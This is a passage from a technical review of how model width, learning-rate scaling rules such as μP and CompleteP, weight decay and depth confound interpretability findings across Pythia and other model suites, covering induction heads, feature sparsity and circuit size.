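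The scaling rule could contribute by changing when mechanisms develop during training. Across the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, and the function-vector scores kept rising until the end of training. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. A model further along in this development would therefore look different at its final checkpoint.

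But the settings don't consistently make larger models learn faster. The embedding learns more slowly in larger models, which would hold them back. The hidden layers of the 6.9B model can change about 1.6 times as much per step as those of the 410M model, which would speed up its learning. By the same reasoning, the 410M model should be behind the 70M model, but Yin and Steinhardt describe a gap that widens with size.

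Weight decay is not a convincing explanation either, because large models still use their induction heads. Weaker decay might leave large models with old induction heads that they no longer need, but then disabling those heads would do no harm. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads hurt this measure more than disabling function-vector heads did. Using only this measure would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion about which heads matter.

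Head dimension is a stronger rival explanation for part of the results, and Yin and Steinhardt raise it themselves. The strongest function-vector heads are in the 1.0B and 1.4B models, which have head dimensions of 256 and 128, while models of similar size have 64 to 80. Adding the function vector restored accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels in most models, but not in the 2.8B model, whose head dimension is 80. Learning rate times width is the same in the 1.4B and 2.8B models, so head dimension fits the difference between them better than hidden-layer movement does.

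The scores show no clear trend with model size. The reported trend appears only when heads are disabled, and that test is much coarser in small models. The top 2% of heads is about one head in the 70M model and about 20 in the 6.9B model. If only one function-vector head is spared, other useful ones may be disabled along with the induction heads, which would make induction heads look more important in the smallest model than they are. This effect would come from the number of heads, not the learning rate.

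The learning rates in the table therefore don't readily explain the shift. For the larger models, the shift still more likely reflects a real change with model size, though the comparison with the 70M model is less certain.

### Sparser features in larger models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked how many neurons a model needs to represent a feature (a recognizable property of the text, such as its language). For over 100 features, they trained simple classifiers on at most k neurons from a feedforward layer, with k from 256 down to 1. A feature is sparsely represented if a classifier does well with very few neurons. They tested seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B and used the best layer in each.

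Sparsity increased with size on average, but features differed:

- Programming languages and facts about people became sparser in larger models.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed.
- Some of the simplest features of the text, in the same category as capitalization, were sparsest in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. Larger models have room to give rarer features their own neurons, and they may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one neuron for all capital letters.

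Feature-learning strength could also contribute, because it changed a measure of superposition in the small networks of Göring and colleagues. But in Pythia it would not easily produce a steady trend. The hidden layers move less per step as model size increases from 70M to 410M, then more again in larger models, so any effect on sparsity should reverse at about 410M.

A more specific problem is that Gurnee and colleagues used the first version of Pythia, in which batch size and the end of the learning-rate schedule still differed between sizes. The learning rate fell to zero only for the 6.9B model, the largest they tested. This removes more of the random movement at the end of training, which might leave neurons with cleaner responses. If so, the largest model would look sparser for a reason unrelated to its size. Repeating the analysis on the retrained suite would remove both differences.

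The number of neurons also matters, because a search through more neurons is more likely to find one that matches a given feature well. The 70M model has about 12,000 neurons in its feedforward layers, and the 6.9B model has about 524,000. This difference also complicates comparisons of how important a neuron is. Disabling one neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model and by 0.2% in the 6.9B model, which may have many other neurons with related functions.

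The scaling rule could plausibly contribute to the average trend, but it is not an obvious cause of it. It is a weaker explanation for why some features change and others do not, since every feature in a model had the same training settings.

### Larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues found that circuits have more components in larger models. For each of four tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both the John-and-Mary task and subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for choosing a later year.

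These correlations are based on at most six models per task, so only the value of 0.9 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The learning rate falls almost every time model size rises, so it would correlate with circuit size nearly as strongly, with the opposite sign. Six models are too few to separate the effects of model size and learning rate.

A larger circuit may also implement the same mechanism. The 70M model has 54 attention heads and feedforward layers in total, while the 2.8B model has 1,056, so the larger model can spread the same computation across more of them.

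Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that differences in circuit structure can be misleading. They studied five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, on a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and has to produce D. They varied the tokens from common to rare and searched for circuits three times in each model at each frequency level, which gave 75 circuits.

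Within each model, the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections that appeared in only one condition's circuit also helped in the others. In every model above 70M parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models used different computations for rare and common tokens.

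Small transformers were trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that the tests could detect a real difference. A different group of components carried out each rule, and the tests detected the difference.

The scaling rule can't explain this result, because each comparison is within one model. The evidence is stronger because the same pattern appears at five model sizes, despite a fivefold range of learning rates. The result also weakens any argument that infers a new mechanism from circuit structure alone, including arguments based on circuit size.

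Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured circuit size differently, by counting how many heads had to be disabled to remove 80% of a model's performance. The results for Pythia do not show a single trend:

| Task | 160M | 1.4B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Copying after a repeated token | Cannot do the task | 22 | 28 |
| Facts that the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 |
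| Facts that all three models know | 135 | 50 | 93 |

The choice of facts changes the count for the 6.9B model from 4 to 93, which is more than the difference in count between some model sizes. The scaling rule probably matters less here than in most comparisons because learning rate times width is nearly equal in the three models, although the embedding's learning rate falls fivefold.

Venkatesh also found much smaller circuits in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values. Venkatesh attributes the difference to this sharing but acknowledges that the two families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. In this comparison, settings are confounded with architecture rather than with size.

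### When a confound hides a change

A confound can also make two models look alike. Suppose greater width alone would make a head form in 30% fewer steps, but the wider model's lower learning rate increases the number of steps by about 40%. The head would then form at about the same step in both models, and a researcher might conclude that size has no effect.

One result from Tigges and colleagues is open to this objection. They found that abilities and the heads behind them tend to emerge after similar numbers of tokens at every model size. Induction heads, for example, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common skills before rare ones, whatever their size. But the Pythia models they studied also share a data order, batch size and shape of learning-rate schedule. These shared settings could explain the similar timing, as could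 opposite effects of width and learning rate that cancel out. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their results are specific to Pythia.

Cancellation is a much less plausible explanation for their main finding, that the algorithm is stable. They worked out how the 160M model completes the John-and-Mary sentence. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" or suppresses "John". They then measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. The share was generally above 50% in all the models from 160M to 2.8B, and above 70% for the last step.

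The individual heads changed far more than the algorithm. In the 160M model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. Late in training, another head stopped finding the next item in a sequence just as a third head started doing so.

The scaling rule could hide a change of algorithm here only if larger size favoured a new solution and the other settings cancelled that effect at every size tested. These models differ 3.3-fold in width and 3.75-fold in learning rate, with depths from 12 to 32 layers and head dimensions from 64 to 256, and the settings do not all change in step. An algorithm that appears in all of these models is probably robust to each of these changes, at least over this range. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than a sweep of width alone would be, but weaker evidence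 about the effect of width.

The evidence covers only one simple task in detail, and the mechanism differs slightly between model sizes. The larger models use duplicate-token heads, but the 160M model doesn't. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, could show different trends.

### How exposed each finding is

The ranking below reflects how easily Pythia's scaling rule could produce each finding or hide a change that contradicts it. The ranking is a judgement based on published settings, and even the findings at the top could be real effects of size.

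| Finding | Settings that could matter | Likely influence on the finding | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and circuits settle earlier in larger models | Learning rate, weight decay | Same direction | High |
| The 6.9B and 12B models learn the John-and-Mary task more slowly | Initialization, learning rate | Same direction, but two other tasks show no delay | High |
| Abilities emerge after similar numbers of tokens | Learning rate, shared schedule and data order | Could hide an effect of size | Medium to high |
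| Features become sparser on average | Batch size and final learning rate in the first version | Possibly the same direction for the 6.9B model | Medium |
| Larger models have larger circuits | Learning rate, which falls as size rises | Unknown | Medium |
| Function-vector heads matter more in larger models | Head dimension, learning rate | Mixed | Medium |
| Previous-token heads emerge earlier in larger models | Learning rate × width | Same direction from 14M to 70M, opposite from 70M to 410M | Low to medium |
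| The John-and-Mary algorithm is stable from 160M to 2.8B | All settings that vary | Would have to cancel a change at every size | Low |
| Circuits that look different perform the same computation within a model | None, because each comparison is within one model | None | Very low |

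## What happens to representations when width grows and feature learning is held fixed?

By most measures, networks become more alike as they widen, provided the scaling rule doesn't also weaken feature learning. The evidence comes from image classifiers, small transformers and recurrent networks trained under μP. Wider networks still reach a lower loss in these experiments, and the gap tends to grow during training. The experiments measured similarity and loss but didn't examine circuits.

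### Why wide networks should agree

Researchers can't compare the weights of a narrow and a wide network one by one, so they compare quantities that average over units. One is a layer's feature kernel, which measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs x and x′:

Φ(x, x′) = [φ(h₁(x))φ(h₁(x′)) + … + φ(hₙ(x))φ(hₙ(x′))] / n

An average of n roughly independent terms varies between random initializations by about 1/√n. At width 4,096, the variation should be about 35% as large as at width 512. Under μP, training also changes each term by an amount that doesn't depend on n, so in wide networks the average approaches a value that reflects what the layer has learned.

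Under NTP the average also converges, but to its initial value. Agreement between wide networks therefore doesn't show that they learned features. A convincing experiment has to show both that the kernels agree and that training changed them.

### Width sweeps on images and text

Vyas and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on four datasets. They call a property consistent if its values all lie within a small range beyond some width. They also checked that the gap between successive widths shrank. In the main experiments, they used fresh or heavily altered data throughout to avoid effects of memorization.

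| Dataset | Network | Training | Width at which networks agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (generated images in 10 classes) | ResNet-18, a convolutional network | One pass over 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-18 | Four passes with heavy alterations | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Transformer with 4 layers | One pass | About 4,000 |
| C4 (web text) | GPT-2 | 2.5 billion tokens | Agreement early in training only |

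The agreement extended beyond the loss to individual predictions. Throughout training, wide networks gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on a given test image or masked word. In the CIFAR-5M networks, the final block's pre-activations followed a bell curve at the start and a clearly different distribution after training, which was almost the same at every width. So these networks had learned features, and the features were similar across widths. Their kernels, averaged over eight random initializations, also moved closer to those of the widest network as width grew. In the Wikitext models, the attention matrices became nearly identical.

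On the harder tasks the agreement didn't last, because small effects of width accumulate over training. Narrow networks left the common loss curve first, and wider ones followed it for longer. Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext closely fitted the formula

loss = C · n^(−β) + D

where C, β and D are constants fitted for each task. If the networks were only slightly different from infinitely wide ones, theory predicts that β would be 1. The fitted values differed between tasks and were far from 1, so late in training width was no longer a small correction.

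Noise from random initialization explains only part of the gap between narrow and wide networks. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removes much of that noise, but a single wide network still did better than their averaged output. Narrow networks therefore learn something systematically different, even under μP.

The width needed for agreement rises with training time, and Pythia trained on roughly 3,000 times as much text as one pass over Wikitext-103. Pythia's widths run from 512 to 5,120, so most of its models would probably be too narrow to agree by the end of training, even under μP. This is an inference from much smaller models, but it means the convergence results give no reason to dismiss width as a cause of the differences between Pythia models.

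The language results are also limited because the Wikitext models filled in masked words in passages of 35 or 128 tokens, whereas Pythia predicts the next token in much longer texts. The C4 models are closer to Pythia, but Vyas and colleagues had too little computing power to explore them in detail, and they report these models' loss curves but not their representations. Kernels are also a coarse measure because they average over thousands of neurons. A handful of specialized neurons contributes little to that average, so two networks could have nearly equal kernels and still differ in a small circuit.

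### The same widths under other scaling rules

Vyas and colleagues stress that agreement at these widths depends on the parameterization. For example, wider versions of the small image-recognition network described earlier trained more slowly under NTP.

A second comparison used a three-layer network learning a quadratic function. The batches had only 10 examples and the learning rate was close to the largest that worked, so the loss fluctuated sharply. Under μP, even the individual fluctuations lined up across widths, because all the networks received the same data in the same order. When Vyas and colleagues left out μP's output scaling, which gives NTP in the terms used here, the narrower networks learned features faster and the loss curves separated.

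The transformer comparison is less informative. The Wikitext models used SP with Adam and a single learning rate for all widths. The widest models failed to learn at all, and the predictions of the rest didn't move steadily in one direction as width grew. Developers of SP suites lower the learning rate for larger models to avoid this failure, so a comparison without retuning is weak evidence about a suite such as Pythia.

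### Does a trend with size survive under μP?

*Spectral Reach* repeats a size comparison under μP to test whether the original trend came from the scaling rule. The trend concerns the network's neural tangent kernel, recalculated during training. This kernel divides into modes, each a pattern of change in the outputs. The larger a mode's eigenvalue, the faster training can correct errors in that pattern. Modes with large eigenvalues tend to be coarse patterns, so training tends to correct those first and fine details later.

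The study summarizes where training has got to in a single number, the spectral position:

spectral position = g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + …

Here gₖ is the share of the current error signal that lies along mode k, and pₖ is that mode's share of the sum of all the eigenvalues. If a kernel has two modes with eigenvalue shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the spectral position is 0.9 when all the remaining error lies along the first mode and 0.1 when it all lies along the second. A low value means the network has learned the coarse patterns and is now learning finer ones.

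Calculating the whole kernel of a language model is impractical, but the same number follows from the sizes of three gradients:

spectral position = ‖∇L‖² / (‖∂L/∂f‖² · ‖∂f/∂θ‖²)

In this formula, L is the loss, f is the outputs, θ is the weights, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

In language models with 1.2 million to 134 million parameters, trained on short stories, the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models but kept falling in larger ones. *Spectral Reach* attributes this difference to capacity, but acknowledges that under SP, changing width also changes how fast representations evolve, and that either capacity or this change in speed could produce the trend.

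To separate them, the study trained five vision transformers with 0.46 million to 7.1 million parameters under μP to classify CIFAR-5M images. Larger models still reached lower spectral positions, and the study concludes that capacity causes the trend.

The published settings suggest that switching these image classifiers from SP to μP changed little about how their hidden layers were trained. The SP versions had widths of 128, 192 and 360, with learning rates tuned separately for each size. Learning rate times width was 0.037, 0.036 and 0.032, so the rates already fell almost in proportion to 1/width. In the μP versions, the product would be 0.030 at every width. The input layer changed more, since its learning rate fell 3.2-fold under SP and stayed constant under μP. This suggests that the μP rerun mainly tested whether slow learning in the input layer produced the trend.

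The possible confound is much greater in the language models. Their learning rate times width fell from 0.96 in the smallest to 0.12 in the largest, with most of the drop in the three largest models, and their depth rose from 4 layers to 18. The μP rerun didn't include the language models.

Even so, weaker feature learning would probably work against the reported trend. Another experiment froze all but the last layer of each model. Models with trained features reached lower spectral positions than models with random ones, at every size and on both the stories and an image task. Weaker feature learning in the larger language models should therefore have raised their spectral positions, but they were lower. The learning rate could also affect spectral position in other ways, which the study leaves to future work.

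The rerun is reasonable evidence against one rival explanation, in small models on one task, but it doesn't identify the cause. The number of attention heads rose from 3 to 12 along with the width. The study also relies on μP's design to keep feature learning constant and doesn't measure feature movement in these runs. It reports three random seeds for the story and next-pixel models but mentions none for the classifiers.

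The study suggests that larger models have more low-eigenvalue modes that can represent fine detail. In μP networks trained on CIFAR-5M, however, Vyas and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the trained kernels were nearly the same at all widths, but that in wider networks more of the task lay along modes that training corrects quickly. Either property could count as capacity, and the μP rerun doesn't distinguish between them.

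### Separating width from feature learning in recurrent networks

The most complete attempt to vary the two causes separately used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 of these networks, with 50 different random initializations per condition, to find out how much networks that solve the same task differ from one another.

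The four tasks were to remember the latest signal on each of several channels (the flip-flop task), to compare two pulses separated by a delay, to produce a sine wave of a given frequency, and to track a position from speed and direction. Training stopped soon after a network reached a target error, so the networks in each comparison performed about equally well.

They measured differences at three levels:

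- **Dynamics:** They fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next hidden state, then compared the rules after allowing for rotation.
- **Weights:** They compared recurrent weight matrices after finding the best match between the units of the two networks.
- **Behaviour:** They measured the spread of errors across networks on sequences or delays twice as long as those in training.

The study controlled feature learning with a form of μP for Adam that divides the network's output by γN, where N is the width. A larger γ means stronger feature learning, as in the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues. The network also divides the recurrent weights' contribution by N, so a weight change of size η acts like a change of η/N. This has the same effect as the 1/N learning rate that μP prescribes for hidden layers.

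Huang and colleagues varied γ at a fixed width in one set of runs, and in the other they fixed γ at 1 and trained networks with 64, 128 and 256 units. A constant γ doesn't guarantee constant feature learning, so they also measured how much the neural tangent kernel changed direction during training, using a score that is 1 if the direction stays the same and lower if it changes. The average score differed by less than 0.1 between widths on three of the tasks. On the pulse-comparison task, wider networks were slightly lazier.

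| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature learning, same width | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Greater width, same γ | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning was not held perfectly fixed on the pulse-comparison task, where the wider networks were slightly lazier. This doesn't undermine the finding that wider networks have more similar dynamics, because laziness makes dynamics less similar and so would have hidden the effect of width. For weights and behaviour, however, laziness and width both make networks more alike, so laziness could account for some of the similarity.

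A width sweep in which feature learning weakens would therefore exaggerate the effect of width on the weights, and it could shrink or reverse the apparent effect on the dynamics.

Huang and colleagues saw such a reversal when they repeated the width sweep in SP. On three tasks, the results matched those under μP, and feature learning was about equally strong at every width. On the flip-flop task, the widest networks were notably lazier, and dynamics became less alike as width grew instead of more alike. A researcher with only the SP results for that task would have wrongly concluded that greater width itself makes dynamics less alike.

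Of the width sweeps here, this one provides the most direct evidence that a scaling rule can reverse an apparent effect of width on internal computation. The comparison is imperfect because the SP and μP networks also apply the nonlinearity at different points in the update, and the two forms are mathematically equivalent only if their initialization and learning rates match. Feature learning was also unstable in the wide SP flip-flop networks, and a developer might have noticed this and lowered the learning rate.

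The findings also depend on how representations are measured. When Huang and colleagues compared hidden states without regard to their order in time, neither width nor feature-learning strength had a uniform effect. They argue that this measure doesn't capture how a recurrent network computes, but many studies of language models rely on similar measures.

More importantly for questions about scale, Huang and colleagues compared networks only with others of the same width. Even if 50 narrow networks agree with one another and 50 wide ones agree more closely, the two groups could still use different solutions. Vyas and colleagues compared networks across widths, but they measured kernels and predictions, not the steps of a computation. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work, although a change of mechanism is most likely on those tasks.

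### μP as a precaution

*LpWM* uses μP in testing whether sparse representations, in which many entries are exactly zero, make an environment's dynamics easier to predict. It does not test parameterization as a confound. The experiments varied the size of the representation from 384 to 4,096 but kept the main part of the image encoder at width 384.

On a block-pushing task, sparse representations raised planning success by up to 57% when the predictor had intermediate complexity. The researchers retuned the base learning rate and the regularizer strength for each predictor and size. Each result is therefore a fair estimate of what that configuration can do, but the training recipe wasn't constant across widths. The study also doesn't estimate how much SP would have distorted the comparison.

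### Induction heads in very wide networks

Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinitely wide networks that learn features could help explain how induction heads emerge. An induction head is recognizable by its attention pattern, so if these patterns converge as networks widen, a moderately wide model should show what happens in much wider ones, and theorists could study the limit directly. Vyas and colleagues mention this as an implication, along with in-context learning and activation outliers, but didn't test it.

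Later theory shows that the answer depends on how a transformer gets wider. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed and made each head larger. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that under SGD, widening a transformer this way eventually makes all the heads in a layer identical.

Part of the reason is μP's attention multiplier. An attention score is a sum of d products divided by d, where d is the head dimension. At the start of training the products have random signs, so their sum is about √d and the score is about 1/√d. Very large heads therefore all start by spreading their attention evenly. The other quantities that drive a head's learning are averages over its dimensions, and these also become equal across heads, so every head in the layer learns the same pattern.

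In vision transformers with 16 heads, Bordelon and colleagues found that after 2,500 training steps the variance in attention between heads fell roughly as 1/d² under μP, but did not fall with the usual multiplier of 1/√d. They note that this is consistent with Vyas and colleagues' finding that attention matrices converge, and that identical heads could be a disadvantage on tasks that need several attention patterns.

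An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. The limit doesn't rule out this circuit, because the two heads are in different layers. But in the limit, a single layer couldn't contain both an induction head and heads that do something else, as layers in real language models do.

The alternative is to keep the head dimension fixed and add heads. The heads then stay different from one another, and the theory predicts a stable distribution of attention patterns across them. The network's outputs and the kernels of the residual stream still converge. If the distribution is also stable in language models, adding heads would leave the proportion of induction heads about the same. Pythia is closer to this case, since most of the extra width in its largest model comes from additional heads.

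Depth is another confound when comparing models of different sizes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found induction heads at different relative depths in small and large models. In small models with only attention layers, they formed in the last layer. In models with five or six layers that also had feedforward layers, they formed mostly in the second-to-last. In models with 24 or 40 layers, most formed in the first half. Because depth varied across these models, we can't attribute the shift to width, and a theory of width at fixed depth can't explain it.

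In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weight space, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Describing training in so few dimensions could make it easier to compare models of different widths, but their scaling result concerns context length.

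Researchers run μP width sweeps on language models, usually to check whether training is stable and learning rates transfer. *Extending μP* (2026), for example, trained NanoGPT and Llama 2 models at several widths with a range of optimizers, and measured average activations and the best learning rates. These measurements don't show what individual heads or neurons do.

No published study appears to have traced a circuit in language models across a μP width sweep, so the suggestion about induction heads remains untested. The μP versions of Cerebras-GPT would allow a partial test, though their training data also grows with model size.

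## How well does μP hold feature learning fixed in real training runs?

μP only partly holds feature learning fixed in real training runs. It equalizes how fast features change in narrow and wide transformers early in training, but later the rate depends mainly on how weight decay scales with width. Its width rules also don't cover added depth, and they can fail in mixture-of-experts models. Researchers who use μP to rule out parameterization as a cause of changes in mechanisms therefore have to check that feature learning stayed constant.

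### Long runs and finite widths

Real runs have far more training steps than μP's derivation allows for, yet its learning rates still transfer fairly well. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained transformers with widths of 128, 512 and 2,048 for 125,000 steps, which is about 61 times the largest width. The best base learning rate, chosen from a grid with fourfold spacing, was the same at all three widths. Across more than a dozen variants and a larger experiment with up to 10 billion parameters, transferred rates were near the best in most settings.

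Two models can have the same best learning rate even if their features change by different amounts, because the best rate also depends on when training becomes unstable. Kosson and colleagues describe the link between equal feature change and a shared best rate as a heuristic without guarantees.

The late deviations in the experiments by Vyas and colleagues suggest that finite width matters more as training continues. Bordelon and colleagues saw the same effect in small vision transformers. Early in training, the squared difference between a model's outputs and those of an approximately infinite model shrank in proportion to one over the number of heads. Later in training, the difference shrank more slowly as the number of heads increased.

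### Why updates stop aligning with activations

The assumption about alignment fails sooner. Kosson and colleagues consider one layer with weights W, a batch of inputs X and outputs Y = WX. They write the relative change in the outputs after one update as

‖ΔY‖ / ‖Y‖ = (update alignment / weight alignment) · ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

update alignment = ‖ΔW·X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖X‖)

weight alignment = ‖W·X‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖X‖)

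Random initial weights have an alignment of about 1/√n, where n is the width. μP assumes that the update alignment doesn't depend on width, so the ratio of update alignment to initial weight alignment grows as √n. To cancel this growth, the relative weight update has to shrink as 1/√n, which under Adam requires a learning rate of order 1/n.

The assumption holds for SGD with a batch of one example, because the gradient is then a multiple of the input. With B tokens in a batch, each token's output also changes because of the other B − 1 tokens. Each of those effects is weaker by a factor of about 1/√n, but their random sum grows as √B, so they dominate when the batch is much larger than the width. In a simple model of gradient noise, Kosson and colleagues find that

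update alignment ≈ √(1/n + 1/B + s/(1 + s))

where s measures how strongly the gradients of different tokens agree. Their language-model batches contained 1,048,576 tokens. If s is 0.1, the formula gives an update alignment of 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, which is almost independent of width. If s falls to zero, the values become 0.088 and 0.022. These equal the initial weight alignments, so the ratio is one at both widths and there is nothing left for μP to cancel.

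Measurements on LLaMA-architecture models followed this pattern. The alignment ratio depended on width at first but quickly fell to about one, even without weight decay. Haas and colleagues had found little sign that alignment depends on width, but they measured the weight change accumulated since initialization rather than the change from a single update, which might explain the disagreement.

Pythia's batches contain about 400 times as many tokens as its widest model has dimensions. Judging by the batch size, Pythia's updates probably lost their alignment early too.

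### How weight decay takes over

In AdamW, weight decay shrinks the weights while gradient updates enlarge them until the two effects balance. At that point, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. When μP lowers η, the effect on relative update size therefore depends on whether λ also changes.

Standard weight decay leaves λ unchanged, so decay per step weakens as the model widens. Independent weight decay raises λ to keep ηλ constant. The table applies the formulas of Kosson and colleagues to a model 16 times as wide as the base model. The last two columns give the wider model's relative feature change per step, divided by the base model's.

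| Scaling rule | Learning rate | λ | At the start | After alignment fades and weights balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP, standard decay | 1/16 | Unchanged | 1 | 1/4 |
| μP, independent decay | 1/16 | 16 times | 1 | 1 |
| No scaling with width | Unchanged | Unchanged | 16 | 1 |

Kosson and colleagues compared independent and standard weight decay by training LLaMA models, the largest with a width of 2,048 and a billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens (about 19,000 steps). Learning rates transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay, and runs with no decay fell in between. In a representative layer, the relative feature change matched across widths throughout training only with independent decay. With standard decay, the wider network's features changed less than the narrower one's later in training, even though standard decay follows μP's prescription more closely.

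The last two rows of the table differ only at the start, where μP reduces the feature change 16-fold. Kosson and colleagues conclude that in long runs μP mostly acts as extra warmup, an initial period of smaller steps. When they dropped μP's learning-rate scaling, even a linear warmup over half the run gave poor transfer. Multiplying the learning rate by a factor that rose exponentially from 1/16 to 1 worked well, though it was less stable at high learning rates.

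Independent weight decay doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate transfers across widths. Lingle tested it with λ fixed at 0.001, and the best learning rate shifted with width, possibly because the larger models became unstable. The best combination of learning rate and weight decay did appear to transfer. With standard weight decay, the best learning rate differed between the smallest model and the two larger ones.

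Pythia appears to use the same weight decay coefficient λ at every model size, while its learning rate falls with size, as with standard decay. If weight updates and decay reach balance, the relative weight update in the 12B model is about 35% of that in the 70M model and 63% of that in the 410M model. With an alignment ratio near one, the change in hidden features per step would shrink by the same factors. These are inferences from published settings, and the 12B model may never have reached balance, because it trained for fewer than two decay timescales.

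The earlier estimate assumed full alignment, so its result, that the hidden layers of the 12B model move about twice as much per step as those of the 410M model, is a reasonable guide only to early training. Later in training, "larger means lazier" may hold for more of the suite than the estimate suggests.

### Adding depth

Most model suites also vary in depth, and a deeper model sums more contributions in its residual stream. One remedy is to multiply each block's output F by a power of the number of layers L:

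h_(l+1) = h_l + L⁻ᵃ F(h_l)

An ordinary transformer has no such factor, so a = 0. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a = 0 with a = 1/2 and a = 1. It calls a layer lazy if, as the network grows, the effect of updating the layer's weights approaches that of a linear approximation around their initial values.

They illustrate the difference with a network of width one, in which each block multiplies its input h by two weights, w₁ and w₂. An update changes the block's contribution by

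L⁻ᵃ (w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₁Δw₂) h

The first two terms make up the linear approximation. To keep the total movement of the residual stream constant, each weight has to move by about L^(a−1), which makes the linear terms of order 1/L and the last term of order L^(a−2). The ratio of the last term to the linear terms therefore scales as L^(a−1). With a = 1/2, going from 6 layers to 36 reduces this ratio to about 41% of its original value, whereas with a = 1 it stays the same at any depth. In simulations of this small network, leaving out the factor made training diverge at large depth.

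Dey and colleagues call the rule with a = 1 CompleteP. It was the only one under which the best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed stable as they added layers. It also gave the lowest loss in models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings:

| Shape | μP without depth scaling | a = 1/2 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

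CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation for the first shape and 34.4% less for the second. This shows that the depth rule affects training, but the direct test of laziness used the network of width one, so how much lazier a 36-layer transformer is than a 6-layer one under another rule remains an inference. CompleteP also increases the hidden layers' λ in proportion to width, so it includes the independent form of weight decay.

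The choice of a could matter a great deal for attention. Bordelon and colleagues show that the weights inside attention blocks stop changing in the limit of infinite depth unless a = 1, even though the residual stream still learns features. If the heads also become infinitely large and a = 1/2, the attention scores stay at zero, so every head averages over positions and the network could never form an induction head.

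*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier work reached different rules. If each block contains a single weight matrix, both 1/√L and 1/L satisfy the paper's conditions for stable feature learning. If each block contains two or more, as in transformers, products of updates appear, as in the example above, and keeping them at full strength requires 1/L. In tests on GPT-2-style models, the 1/L rule gave stable feature learning and reliable transfer, while SP and the 1/√L rule often didn't.

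The derivation of the depth rule starts from one gradient step on one example in a linear network. Extending it to real training requires further assumptions, including that updates align with features. The depth rule could therefore drift late in training, as the width rule does.

Pythia follows none of these rules exactly. Its initialization scales the matrices that write to the residual stream by 1/L, which resembles CompleteP at the start of training. But across the suite, learning rate times width stays roughly constant while depth rises sixfold, and its listed settings include no multiplier that would scale down the updates. This comparison is also an inference from the settings.

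### Larger heads or more heads

Two μP sweeps over the same widths can produce different attention heads, depending on how they increase width. Enlarging the heads eventually makes all the heads in a layer behave identically, while adding heads of a fixed size preserves a range of attention patterns.

This collapse would change circuits, though ordinary models only move towards it. At the 1/d² rate that Bordelon and colleagues measured in vision transformers, raising the head dimension d from 64 to 256 would cut the variance between heads to a sixteenth. A researcher might then conclude that wide models need fewer distinct heads, when the heads became more alike because of how the model was widened.

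The usual attention multiplier, 1/√d, preserved the variety in those experiments and transferred learning rates about as well as μP's 1/d. But Bordelon and colleagues prove that 1/√d has no stable limit under SGD, because after two or more steps the backpropagated gradients grow without bound as d increases, even if the experimenter rescales the updates to the queries and keys.

They also trained language models on C4 for 10,000 steps with Adam, starting from a four-layer model with eight heads of dimension eight. Adding heads lowered the loss by a similar amount under either multiplier, but enlarging the heads lowered it substantially more with 1/√d than with 1/d. This fits the idea that near-identical heads waste capacity, though the loss alone isn't enough to establish it.

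The model with larger heads and the one with more heads had extremely similar residual-stream kernels. An experimenter who checked only these kernels could miss a difference between the heads.

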